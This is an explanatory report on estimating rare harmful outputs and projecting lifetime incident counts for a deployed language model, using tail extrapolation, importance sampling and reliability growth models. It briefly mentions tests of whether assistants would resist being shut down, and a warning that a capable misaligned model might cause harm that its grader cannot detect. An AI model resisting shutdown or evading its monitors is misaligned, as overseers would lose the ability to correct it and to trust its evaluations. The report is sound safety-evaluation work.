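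Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence. In a more realistic version, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for the riskiest query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. When a query in the larger set succeeded more than half the time but no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75 percent of the time. However, 100 answers are too few to measure a probability much below 1 percent, so this version tested forecasts of fairly common failures.

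The team also tried the method on ordinary use. They had a model write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the assistants multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether to resist being shut down. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's. The probabilities in this test were again mostly large, and the answers may not match what a model does when it isn't given two options to choose from.

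None of the tests came close to the scale of a deployed chatbot. The largest sets had 500,000 queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as the longest extrapolation in the paper. Jones and colleagues argue that this is only a little further along the same line, which is true if the line stays straight, but any error in its slope makes the forecast less accurate with every step.

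### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies where the errors come from. The forecast depends on the line staying straight out to the scale of deployment and on the test including the kinds of queries that will turn out to be the riskiest.

Even when both hold, the forecast is too high on average. The method treats the top score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 score. The score's true rarity varies by chance, and on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average, so the fitted line climbs too fast. With the paper's figures, a true value of 1 in 950 for Model M at 100,000 questions would typically be forecast as about 1 in 140. This bias probably helps explain why the forecasts in the misuse tests were too high about two-thirds of the time. An analyst can remove the average bias, but not the random error, by changing how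 the method assigns rarities to the scores.

If the line bends, the forecast is too low when high scores are more common than a straight line implies, and too high when they are less common.

A rare kind of query that the test misses is more dangerous because it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one health question in 20,000 is in a language in which Model M often confuses units, and it gets one in 1,000 of those questions wrong. A test of 1,000 questions has a 95 percent chance of including none of them. A billion questions would include 50,000 of them and produce 50 bad answers in addition to the 69 forecast. Fitting a better curve to the test scores would not help, because the scores contain no information about the missing language.

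Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They scored each message by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the riskiest message was too low. In one example, which the paper chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

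The contrast with the earlier results probably comes from the queries. Jones and colleagues had a model write all the queries about a substance from the same instructions, so the queries were presumably much more alike than messages from thousands of strangers. An offensive first word is a mild failure, and nobody knows whether more serious failures behave the same way. But the WildChat result is more relevant to a lifetime projection because it is based on messages from real users.

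#### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small group and a large one, forecast the large group's top scores from the small group, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They allow only adjustments that would lower a query's risk, to discourage the model from becoming more predictable by becoming worse.

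They tried this on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret, and on a simulated maze with rare traps. They designed both so that a small test would usually miss the most dangerous cases. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in the maze, so the typical error fell by factors of about eight and four. Simply training the model to be safer reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six in the password game, but did about as well as the new method in the maze.

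The gain was much smaller on the toxic WildChat messages, where the team used a gentler version of the training. Squared error fell by a median factor of 3.3, so the typical error roughly halved. A developer would also have to do this training before release and choose which kinds of failure to make predictable, so it can't help with a harm nobody anticipated.

### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

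An extrapolation is only as accurate as the elicitation probabilities it uses. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 by repeated sampling can take about a million samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Importance sampling reduces this number by sampling from a second model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

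Suppose Model M gives a certain bad answer to a question once in 10,000 tries, and a deliberately less safe version gives the same answer half the time. Five hundred samples from Model M would probably include no bad answers, while 500 from the less safe version would include about 250. Each of those counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure, because the answer is 5,000 times less likely from Model M. The total is 250/5,000 = 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or one in 10,000. In general, the estimate from k samples is

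(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q its probability under the less safe one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how likely five small open models were to respond harmfully to 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent. Importance sampling matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

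These savings apply to repeated answers to one given query, so they don't mean that a developer could replace 360 million test conversations with 18 million. Much of the difficulty in testing Model M is finding the queries on which it fails. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without changing their meaning, the chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. All these methods therefore assume that test queries come from the same distribution as future ones, down to the wording. Replaying real conversations helps, but those conversations won't reflect later changes in how people use the model.

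The paper also used its estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for the forecast, and because the team split the reworded requests at random, versions of the same request would have ended up in both sets.

#### How far down the estimates reach

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer outputs, but harmless ones. They estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories would write text that was very hard to read. Their program repeatedly rewrote the end of a story, favored versions with extreme readability scores, and then corrected for that preference. Direct sampling with the same number of generated tokens found few or no examples of the rarest texts. The paper's lay summary reports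 that 8 million generations were enough to study texts with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

Nobody can check such a figure by direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues found that a longer run might change their tail estimates substantially, although the order of magnitude was probably right. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested the same approach on events whose true probabilities they had established independently. With it, they found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

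Yang's team trains the second model to produce the rare event. They checked their results on over 300 such events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. This is the best evidence so far that anyone can measure very rare outputs, but the largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were simple ones, such as the appearance of particular tokens, not harmful advice.

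When importance sampling fails, it is usually because the second model fails differently from the first. Suppose Model M gives two kinds of wrong dose equally often, but the less safe version almost always gives only one of them. Most estimates will then be half the true value. Occasionally the sample will include the other kind, with a very large weight, and the estimate will be far too high. Yang and colleagues designed their training to avoid this, but an analyst who sees a stable estimate can't be sure that it includes every kind of failure.

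#### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model but blend it with the original. They measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common and extend the trend to the original model. If the failure rate was 10 percent when the original made up 70 percent of the blend, 1 percent when it made up 80 percent, and 0.1 percent when it made up 90 percent, the forecast for the original alone would be 0.01 percent.

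Pernice and Aranguri tried this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using harmful requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. They wanted to separate the requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never would. The method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling. But this test only measures how well the method ranks requests, whereas a projection needs estimated rates that are close to the true ones. They acknowledge that the straight-line trend is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

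These techniques complement the forecast across queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which describes another sampling method, suggests using its estimates as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues. Outsiders would struggle to run this combination on a commercial model because several of the techniques require access to the model's weights or to a less safe version of it.

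#### The grader's mistakes

Every method that samples free-form answers needs a grader, usually another language model, to decide which ones are bad. Missed failures make the estimate too low, but false alarms can distort it far more. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, every query appears to have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10,000, even if the true figure is one in a trillion. Over a billion health questions, that error rate would add 100,000 false alarms to Model M's 69 real bad answers.

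A developer can reduce this error by having people check the flagged answers, if there are few enough to read. Missed failures are harder to find. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might behave harmfully in ways the grader can't detect.

### Near misses on the road

Road engineers have a similar problem, because serious crashes at any one junction are too rare to show quickly whether a new layout is safe. Since the late 1960s they have also counted near-collisions, which they call traffic conflicts. One common measure is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of two seconds is unremarkable, a gap of half a second is a near miss, and a gap of zero is a crash.

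Suppose a camera films a junction for a month and records 1,000 gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds, 100 shorter than one second and ten shorter than half a second. The count falls by a factor of ten with each half-second, so extending the trend to a gap of zero gives one crash a month. Engineers use extreme value theory to fit this curve more carefully, but the principle is the same as for elicitation probabilities. Both methods measure how close ordinary events come to failure and extend the pattern to events that haven't happened yet.

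Road engineers have two advantages over AI developers. They measure in seconds how close an encounter came to a crash, so they don't need a grader to decide how dangerous it was. They can also compare their forecasts with years of police crash records and adjust the method if the forecasts are wrong, while few kinds of AI harm have a record complete enough to do this.

The method assumes that near misses and crashes come from the same process, which isn't always true even on the road. A driver who pulls through a half-second gap has often seen the other car and is ready to brake, while a driver who crashes may never have looked. If most crashes involve drivers who didn't look, a sign that discourages drivers from taking small gaps could halve the near misses but prevent few crashes.

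Forecasts from elicitation probabilities avoid part of this problem, because they measure the chance of the serious failure itself. The problem returns when a developer uses mild failures to predict severe ones. Suppose Model M recommends a dose at least 10 percent too high 1,000 times, at least 20 percent too high 100 times and at least 30 percent too high ten times. The trend predicts one dose that is at least 40 percent too high and practically rules out a tenfold overdose. But a single misplaced decimal point can cause a tenfold overdose, and counting 10 percent errors doesn't show how often the model will misplace one.

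## Fitting a trend with the Crow-AMSAA model

The calculations for Model M have so far assumed a constant incident rate per conversation. But the rate should fall as the developer fixes the causes of incidents, and a careless update can raise it. Engineers testing new hardware use reliability growth models to estimate how fast a failure rate is changing. The Crow-AMSAA model, a common choice in US defense programs, estimates the trend from failure times alone.

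### From Duane's plots to Crow's model

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US Department of Defense tests equipment, traces these models to Duane's 1964 observations of aircraft accessories under development. Engineers tested the equipment, fixed the causes of its failures and tested it again. When Duane plotted the total number of failures against the total test time, with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. A straight line on such axes is a power law:

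N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, λ sets the scale, and β, the growth parameter, is the slope of the line. If β is 1, doubling the test time doubles the failures, so the rate is constant. If β is 0.5, doubling the time increases failures by only 41 percent, so the system is improving. If β is above 1, failures are becoming more frequent.

Duane's line describes the average but not the scatter around it. Larry Crow, whose work the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularized in the 1970s, treated the failures as a Poisson process with a changing rate. The rate at time t is the slope of N(t):

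λβt^(β−1)

This made it possible to test whether an apparent trend could be due to chance. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* points out that Duane's version doesn't allow such a test.

Sources define β differently. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) makes the failure rate proportional to t^−β, so a larger β means faster improvement. A β of 0.7 in Crow's notation would be 0.3 in the paper's.

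### Fitting Model M on two clocks

The usual way to estimate λ and β is to choose the values that make the observed incident times most probable. For n incidents at times t₁ to tₙ, in a record that ends at time T, the logarithm of that probability is

Σ ln(λβtᵢ^(β−1)) − λT^β

and it is highest when

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)  and  λ = n / T^β

The formula for λ makes the curve pass through the actual count at time T. In the formula for β, later incidents add less to the sum in the denominator, so β is high when incidents bunch toward the end of the record.

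The "time" in these formulas can be weeks since release or total conversations so far.

| Incident | Week | ln(12/week) | Conversations (millions) | ln(720/conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.386 | 45 | 2.773 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.875 | 125 | 1.751 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.539 | 245 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.288 | 405 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.182 | 500 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.087 | 605 | 0.174 |
| Sum | | 3.36 | | 6.72 |

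If time is measured by the calendar, β is 6/3.36 = 1.79, which looks like rapid deterioration, but if it is measured by the number of conversations, β is 6/6.72 = 0.89, which looks like slight improvement.

Both results are correct. Incidents per week were rising because use was rising, while incidents per conversation were falling slightly. The two fits are the same curve for the first 12 weeks. Model M's total conversations grew with the square of time, so β measured in conversations is half of β measured in weeks. Both fits give the same rate at the end of week 12, which is 0.89 incidents a week, or 7.4 per billion conversations.

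They differ only in their projections. The calendar fit gives

6 × (52/12)^1.79 − 6 ≈ 76

more incidents in weeks 13 to 52. This projection assumes that use keeps growing as it did before, which would take Model M to 520 million conversations a week by week 52. The developer expects use to stay at 120 million a week, for a total of 5,520 million conversations by then, and the conversation fit gives

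6 × (5,520/720)^0.89 − 6 ≈ 31

Conversations are the right measure of time here, for the same reason that they were a better unit of exposure than weeks. Measuring time this way gives a projection slightly below the 40 incidents expected at a constant rate.

#### Where the clock starts

A power law is also sensitive to its starting point. Suppose Model M had gone through a preview of 100 million conversations without an incident before its public release. If the analyst counts from the start of the preview, every incident moves 100 million conversations later, β rises from 0.89 to 1.24, and the projection rises from 31 to 59. An incident-free preview is good news, but including it makes the model appear to be getting worse because the incidents now come after a period with none.

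The first incident affects the estimate of β most. It contributes 2.77 of the 6.72 in the sum, more than the last four incidents together. If it had happened in week 1 instead of week 3, β would have been 0.67. An analyst should therefore choose the date from which to measure time before looking at the incidents.

### How uncertain the trend is

Given that six incidents occurred, the model implies that each ln(T/tᵢ) is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/β. Twice β times their sum then follows a chi-squared distribution with 12 degrees of freedom (two for each incident). Such a variable falls between 4.40 and 23.34 in 95 percent of cases, so the 95 percent interval for β on the conversation clock runs from

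4.40 / (2 × 6.72) = 0.33  to  23.34 / (2 × 6.72) = 1.74

Model M could be improving quickly, deteriorating quickly or doing neither. If its true rate per conversation were constant, an estimate of 0.89 or lower would occur 34 percent of the time.

Even this range of β greatly changes the projection, because β is an exponent and the projection covers more than six times the exposure so far. With the expected count to date held at six, a β of 0.33 gives about 6 more incidents and a β of 1.74 gives about 201. The constant-rate interval was 15 to 87, so allowing for a trend makes the range much wider. Also allowing for chance in the count of six would widen it further.

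The estimate of β is also too high on average in small samples, because the sum of the logarithms is in the denominator and unusually small sums raise the estimate more than unusually large ones lower it. For a record that ends at a fixed time, the average estimate is n/(n − 1) times the true value, or 20 percent too high with six incidents. Multiplying the estimate by (n − 1)/n removes the bias.

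| | Calendar clock | Conversation clock |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 95% interval for β | 0.66 to 3.47 | 0.33 to 1.74 |
| Incidents projected for weeks 13–52 | 76 | 31 |
| Range from the interval for β | 10 to 970 | 6 to 201 |
| β after small-sample correction | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| Projection with corrected β | 47 | 21 |

The correction lowers the conversation-clock projection by a third, from 31 to 21. The change is small compared with the range of 6 to 201, but large enough that an analyst should report which version of β a projection uses. An unbiased β still gives a biased projection, because the projection rises faster than β does.

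More incidents reduce the uncertainty in β only gradually. In one of ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Model Examples*, a prototype failed 22 times in a 620-hour test during which engineers changed its design. The estimated β was 0.61, with a 90 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.94. In another, five helicopters had 70 failures in 500 flight hours. The estimated β was 0.81, and the interval just excluded 1 when calculated by one method and just included it when calculated by another. If Model M's true β were 0.89, it would typically take nearly 300 incidents to show with 95 percent confidence that the model was improving.

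### What the model assumes about an AI system

The Crow-AMSAA model was designed for a piece of equipment that engineers keep running and repairing, which only loosely describes an AI model in public use.

#### Steady fixing

A smooth curve implies that the failure rate changes a little with every hour of use. The National Research Council calls this a theoretical problem even for hardware, because the rate should stay constant while the design stays the same and drop when engineers install a fix. AI developers also make changes in steps, and some of these changes raise the failure rate.

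A further difficulty with the conversation clock is that engineers' work on fixes may depend more on the calendar than on the number of conversations. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) dealt with this for self-driving cars by letting the failure rate per mile change with calendar time and multiplying it by the miles driven each day to get the expected number of failures. The same method applied to Model M's conversations projects 30 incidents, almost the same as the 31 on the conversation clock. The two projections would differ more if β were further from 1.

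#### One system in constant conditions

When engineers test several prototypes, they add up the running hours and treat the prototypes as one machine. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* recommends checking whether the prototypes had the same configuration and received the same fixes, and whether the test conditions and the definition of a failure stayed the same. A developer that pools conversations from a consumer chatbot and a coding agent would have to check the same things. If use shifts toward the riskier product, β rises even though neither product has become more dangerous.

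The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test in the cold, fixing the faults they find, and then test in the heat, where it may be less reliable even though it has fewer faults. A chatbot could likewise become less reliable when it enters a new country or begins to handle medical records.

β can also change for reasons other than the model's safety. Late reports lower it because recent incidents are missing from the data, and attackers who learn what works can raise it.

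#### Independent incidents

Clustered incidents can also distort the trend. Suppose a bad update had caused three incidents in week 11 instead of one. The two extra incidents, coming late in the record, would raise β from 0.89 to 1.13 and the projection for weeks 13 to 52 from 31 incidents to 72. A single temporary fault would make an improving model appear to be deteriorating. Clustering would also make the interval for β too narrow, as it does the interval for a constant rate.

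#### Checking the fit

Analysts can test whether a record is consistent with a power law by comparing the actual incident times with those expected from the fitted curve. The usual measure is the Cramér-von Mises statistic, which is larger when the fit is worse. Model M's statistic is 0.02, below the cutoff of 0.162 that ReliaSoft gives for six incidents at the 10 percent significance level.

Model M therefore passes easily, but many different curves would fit six incidents. Its score is also the same on both clocks, because both describe the same curve up to week 12, so an analyst can't use the test to choose a clock. The test can be useful with more data. In JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a guide to statistical software, the example data from a turbine engine clearly fail it.

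### Breaks at model updates

According to ReliaSoft, the Crow-AMSAA model is for tracking reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases. A major update to an AI model can begin a new phase.

Fitting one curve across an update can produce a very large error. Suppose a model causes two incidents in its first 360 million conversations. An update then makes incidents nine times as frequent, and the model causes 18 in the next 360 million. If the new rate continues, the next 4,800 million conversations will bring 240 incidents. But a single Crow-AMSAA curve would have a β of about 2.3 and project around 2,000, because it represents a one-time jump in the incident rate as a gradual rise that will continue.

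Early records rarely contain enough incidents to fit a separate curve to each version of a model. If Model M had received a major update at the end of week 8, there would be three incidents before it and three after. A new curve for the last three would give a β of 1.12, with an interval from 0.23 to 2.69. It would project 50 incidents for weeks 13 to 52, with a range from 2 to about 3,000.

With so few incidents per version, it is better to assume a constant rate within each version. Three incidents in the 400 million conversations since the update would imply 36 in weeks 13 to 52. That estimate is still very uncertain, but it doesn't extrapolate a trend from three incidents.

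### Fixed and unfixed failures

The basic model infers improvement from the timing of failures and ignores what the engineers did about them. Crow later extended it to use this information. The extended model, which ReliaWiki describes, sorts failures into three types:

- Type A failures are those that the developer decides not to fix, perhaps because a fix would cost too much.
- Type BC failures are those that the developer fixes during the period under study.
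- Type BD failures are those that the developer fixes at the end of the period.

Each delayed fix has an effectiveness factor d, the share of that kind of failure that it prevents. ReliaWiki gives an average of about 0.7 and suggests 0.4 or less for a more cautious estimate. When all fixes come at the end of the period, the expected failure rate afterward is

N_A/T + Σ(1 − dᵢ)Nᵢ/T + d̄h

where N_A is the number of type A failures, Nᵢ is the number of failures of each fixable kind, d̄ is the average effectiveness, and h is the rate at which new fixable kinds are appearing.

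Suppose Model M's three wrong drug doses came in weeks 3, 7 and 10, the leaked password in week 5, the defamatory biography in week 9 and the bad tax advice in week 11. The developer does not fix the biography problem, because a filter would block too many legitimate questions about people. At the end of week 12, it releases fixes for the other three problems, each 70 percent effective.

To estimate h, the analyst fits the Crow-AMSAA model to the first incident of each fixable kind. These first incidents occurred after 45, 125 and 605 million conversations, which gives a β of 0.43 after the small-sample correction. The rate h is the number of kinds times β, divided by exposure, or 3 × 0.43/720 million, which is about 1.8 per billion conversations.

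| Source of incidents in weeks 13–52 | Expected number |
|---|---|
| The problem left unfixed | 6.7 |
| What remains of the three fixed problems | 10.0 |
| Correction for kinds not yet seen | 6.0 |
| Total | 22.6 |

The constant-rate projection was 40 without the fixes. The correction is needed because a kind of harm that has already occurred is more likely than average to have occurred by bad luck. Its count therefore tends to overstate its true rate, so fixing it prevents fewer incidents than the count suggests. Without the correction, the projection would be only 17.

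The 17 is also the lowest expected number of incidents this strategy can reach. Even if every fixable kind of harm had already appeared and received a fix that was 70 percent effective, the developer should still expect 17 incidents in weeks 13 to 52. ReliaWiki calls the corresponding reliability the growth potential. To get below 17, the developer would need better fixes or a way to address the biography problem.

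The projected total depends heavily on the effectiveness factor, falling from 30 if the fixes were 40 percent effective to 18 if they were 90 percent effective. The 70 percent average comes from traditional engineering and may not apply to language models, where a fix can block one wording of a request and miss another. A fix is also less effective than it looks if it introduces a new kind of failure.

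The estimate of h is no more reliable, because it comes from three incidents. The Good-Turing method would estimate h from the two fixable kinds of incident that have occurred exactly once, which gives 2.8 per billion instead of 1.8 and raises the total from 23 to 26. Still, the extended model suits AI developers well, because they usually know what they have fixed. They can rerun the prompts that caused an incident, and many variations of them, to measure how often the fix works instead of relying on an average.

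### When improvement stops

A power law with β below 1 implies that the failure rate will keep falling toward zero, but more and more slowly. Jones (2024) of NASA argues in *The abcd Reliability Growth Model* that failure rates often decline for a while and then stay constant. If engineers fit the standard model to such a system, their estimate of how fast it is improving falls toward zero as they add more data. They may conclude that it is still improving slowly when improvement has stopped. The abcd model allows for a period of decline followed by a constant rate.

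With β at 0.89, if Model M stopped improving at the end of week 12, its incident rate would stay at 7.4 per billion conversations and the projection would rise from 31 incidents to 36. With β at 0.33, the low end of the interval, the projection would rise from 6 to 13. The lowest projections therefore depend most on the assumption that improvement will continue.

A language model could reach such a floor because its developer fixes the common problems first and is left with rare ones that are hard to find. The developer may also move its engineers to the next model while people keep using the old one for months.

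### The National Research Council's objections

The National Research Council panel considered growth models reasonable for planning how much testing a new system will need, because little else is known at that stage. It thought they were appropriate for tracking reliability during development if analysts checked the assumptions. But it suspected that many analysts were only fitting curves, in which case ordinary regression would probably work as well.

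The panel did not support using the models for forecasts without comprehensive validation. It expected validation to regularly show that the models can't predict reliability "past the very near future". Its general concerns were that time on test is often a poor predictor of reliability, and that the models usually ignore test conditions.

A lifetime projection is this kind of forecast. The panel was writing about military equipment, which engineers test under more controlled conditions than a public chatbot, so its warning probably applies even more strongly here.

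The panel's advice on planning, which may be more useful to AI developers, was to take β from earlier systems with a similar structure. Suppose a developer's previous five models all had values between 0.6 and 1.0, measured on complete records. Using that range for Model M would give between 14 and 40 incidents in weeks 13 to 52, compared with 6 to 201 from Model M's own record. The narrower range depends on the assumption that Model M will improve in the same way as its predecessors, which new abilities, such as access to a user's email, could make false.

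### The record on self-driving cars

The longest record of growth models applied to AI comes from self-driving cars, and most of it is now historical. Companies testing cars in California had to report every disengagement, meaning each time the software or the safety driver ended autonomous driving. Disengagements were common enough to show a trend, and the companies also reported the miles they drove.

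In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) proposed growth models as an alternative to testing one fixed version of a car for an impractical number of miles, and fitted curves to disengagement totals from 2015 to 2017. Zhao and colleagues later fitted several growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data and compared their forecasts with what happened next. They improved the forecasts by using each model's past errors to correct its next prediction, a method called recalibration.

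This kind of check is essential because nobody knows beforehand which growth model will work. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), explains that too little is known about how the cars' software learns for anyone to choose a model in advance. But recalibration requires a history of forecasts and outcomes, which a newly released AI model doesn't have.

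Hong and colleagues analyzed 479 disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They compared three standard growth curves, though not Crow's power law, with a flexible curve that could follow any pattern of change.

| Company | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles at the start | At the end | Best of the three standard curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | about 0.1 | about 0.05 | Gompertz |
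| Cruise | 154 | about 0.2 | about 0.05 | Gompertz |
| Pony AI | 43 | about 10 | about 0.1 | Weibull |
| Zoox | 58 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 | Musa-Okumoto |

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks, because all its early disengagements came from two cars that drove very few miles.

Waymo's results show the danger of extrapolation, because two curves that fitted its record almost equally well predict very different long-run totals. The Gompertz curve scored 2769.70 and the Musa-Okumoto curve 2769.78 on AIC, a standard measure on which lower is better. But a Gompertz curve levels off at a finite number of failures, while a Musa-Okumoto curve with a falling rate keeps rising. On the fitted Gompertz curve, a car driving 1,000 miles a day would have about 60 disengagements in the first two years and only about 26 more after that, however long it kept driving.

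Even the improvement at Waymo is uncertain. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same data by month and found that Waymo's event rate per mile fell by about 2 percent a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson process, and after they adjusted for this, the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. Cruise's decline of 7 percent a month and Pony AI's of 14 percent remained clear. Since Waymo's 224 events over 2.7 million miles didn't show a clear trend, it is not surprising that six incidents can't establish one for Model M.

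Fitting a growth model to disengagements does not test how well it predicts harm, because a safety driver may take over when there is no danger or fail to take over when there is. Zhao and colleagues warn that the disengagement rate is not an indicator of safety, and Pan and colleagues advise against combining disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more serious.

### No fit yet for language models

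No one appears to have published a fit of the Crow-AMSAA model, or any other reliability growth model, to harmful incidents caused by a language model. The closest work is on service outages, which are easier to count.

In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected 91 failures from OpenAI's public status page between May and October 2024. The failure rate they plotted for ChatGPT started high and then leveled off. They compared this to the early failures of a new product, but called the interpretation purely suggestive. ChatGPT was about 18 months old when their data began, so the high initial rate can't represent the period just after its launch.

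*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (Yim, 2025) uses a much longer record, covering seven years of outages in machine learning services with billions of users. Many growth models assume that software starts with a fixed number of faults, which engineers gradually remove. Yim found that simple one-parameter models didn't fit these outages well, partly because frequent updates keep adding faults while engineers remove old ones. The monthly count rose, fell and leveled off at different times. General forecasting methods did better, and the best one predicted a year of outages from one type of cause with an error below 6 percent. But that method was fitted to years of monthly data, and a model released 12 weeks ago has only about three months of data.

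The main obstacle to doing the same for harm is the lack of suitable records. Pan and colleagues call for a shared record that links each failure to exposure, the software version and any fix that followed. A developer could keep such a record for its own models now and use it to test whether a trend fitted to a model's first 12 weeks would have predicted the harm over the rest of its lifetime.

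## Allowing for changes in use

Most of the projections for Model M have assumed that the next 4,800 million conversations will be like the first 720 million and will end on schedule at week 52. The developer could be wrong about the number of conversations, who holds them and why, or when they end. A difference in any of these would change lifetime harm even if the model stayed the same.

### How much people use the model

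Twice as many conversations of the same kind bring twice as many incidents, so an error in forecast use carries straight through to the total. With Model M's rate of 8.3 incidents per billion conversations, four forecasts of use give these results:

| Use after week 12 | Conversations in weeks 13–52 (millions) | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Steady until a successor arrives at the end of week 26, then halves every four weeks | 2,400 | 20 |
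| Steady at 120 million a week | 4,800 | 40 |
| Keeps growing by 10 million a week each week | 12,800 | 107 |
| Grows fivefold every five months | 30,100 | 250 |

The last row is extreme but based on a real case. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Few products can grow that fast for 40 weeks. A developer should be able to rule out some of these rows, though outsiders usually can't, because the developer sets the prices and usage limits and knows how much computing capacity it has.

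### When the mix changes

Suppose that 95 percent of Model M's conversations are ordinary chats, which cause two incidents per billion, and 5 percent are agent tasks, which cause 128 per billion. The overall rate is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 128 = 8.3

which is the rate in Model M's record. If agent tasks make up 30 percent of use from week 13, the overall rate becomes

0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 128 = 39.8

and the next 4,800 million conversations bring about 191 incidents instead of 40. The model is no more dangerous at either job than it was before. Even if the agent share rises gradually, from 5 percent in week 12 to 30 percent in week 52, the expected number is about 115.

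The remedy is to estimate a separate rate for each kind of use, or stratum, and weight the rates by the mix expected in the future:

λ(t) = Σ_s w_s(t) × λ_s

Here w_s(t) is the share of use in stratum s at time t, and λ_s is that stratum's incident rate. Epidemiologists use a similar method to compare death rates in a country with a young population and one with an older population. They calculate each country's death rate in each age group, then apply both sets of rates to one standard population.

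Without this step, a safer model can appear to be getting worse. If Model M's developer halved both rates while the agent share grew to 30 percent, the overall rate would still rise from 8.3 to 19.9.

Reweighting makes the projection less biased but more uncertain. The rates above imply that about 4.6 of the first six incidents would occur in agent tasks and 1.4 in chats. If five actually occurred in agent tasks and one in chats, the estimated rates are 139 and 1.5 per billion, and the projection at a 30 percent agent share is 205 incidents. But the agent rate is based on five incidents in 36 million tasks, so its exact 95 percent interval is 45 to 324 per billion. That uncertainty alone gives a range of about 70 to 470 incidents. The projection that ignores the mix, 40 incidents, is below this range.

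Narrower strata have steadier rates but each contains fewer incidents. With six incidents, an analyst can probably justify two strata, or three at most. The analyst should choose them using a criterion that doesn't come from the incidents, such as whether the model can act without a person's approval.

Reweighting also assumes that only the mix has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a deployed system can face a new population and faulty data at the same time, and that a performance estimate can be inaccurate if it allows for only one. For Model M, an update that weakened a safeguard just as agent tasks became popular would raise both λ_s and w_s.

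### Uses with no record

Some future uses will have little or no history. Suppose one million of Model M's early conversations were agent tasks with access to a user's email, and none caused an incident. By the rule of three, the incident rate for such tasks could be as high as three per million. If they make up 5 percent of use in weeks 13 to 52, or 240 million tasks, the upper limit is 720 incidents, though this isn't a forecast. If email access didn't exist in the first 12 weeks, we can't calculate an upper limit, because we have no early tasks from which to estimate the rate.

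New uses can arrive quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists an appendix added 26 days later on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A projection based on public incidents from Astra's first three weeks would have included none involving dots.

An analyst can apply the rate from the most similar existing use, with a much wider range, or the developer can introduce the new use slowly. About 23 million email tasks without an incident would bring the upper limit on their incident rate down to 128 per billion, the rate for other agent tasks. At 6 million tasks a week, this would take about four weeks.

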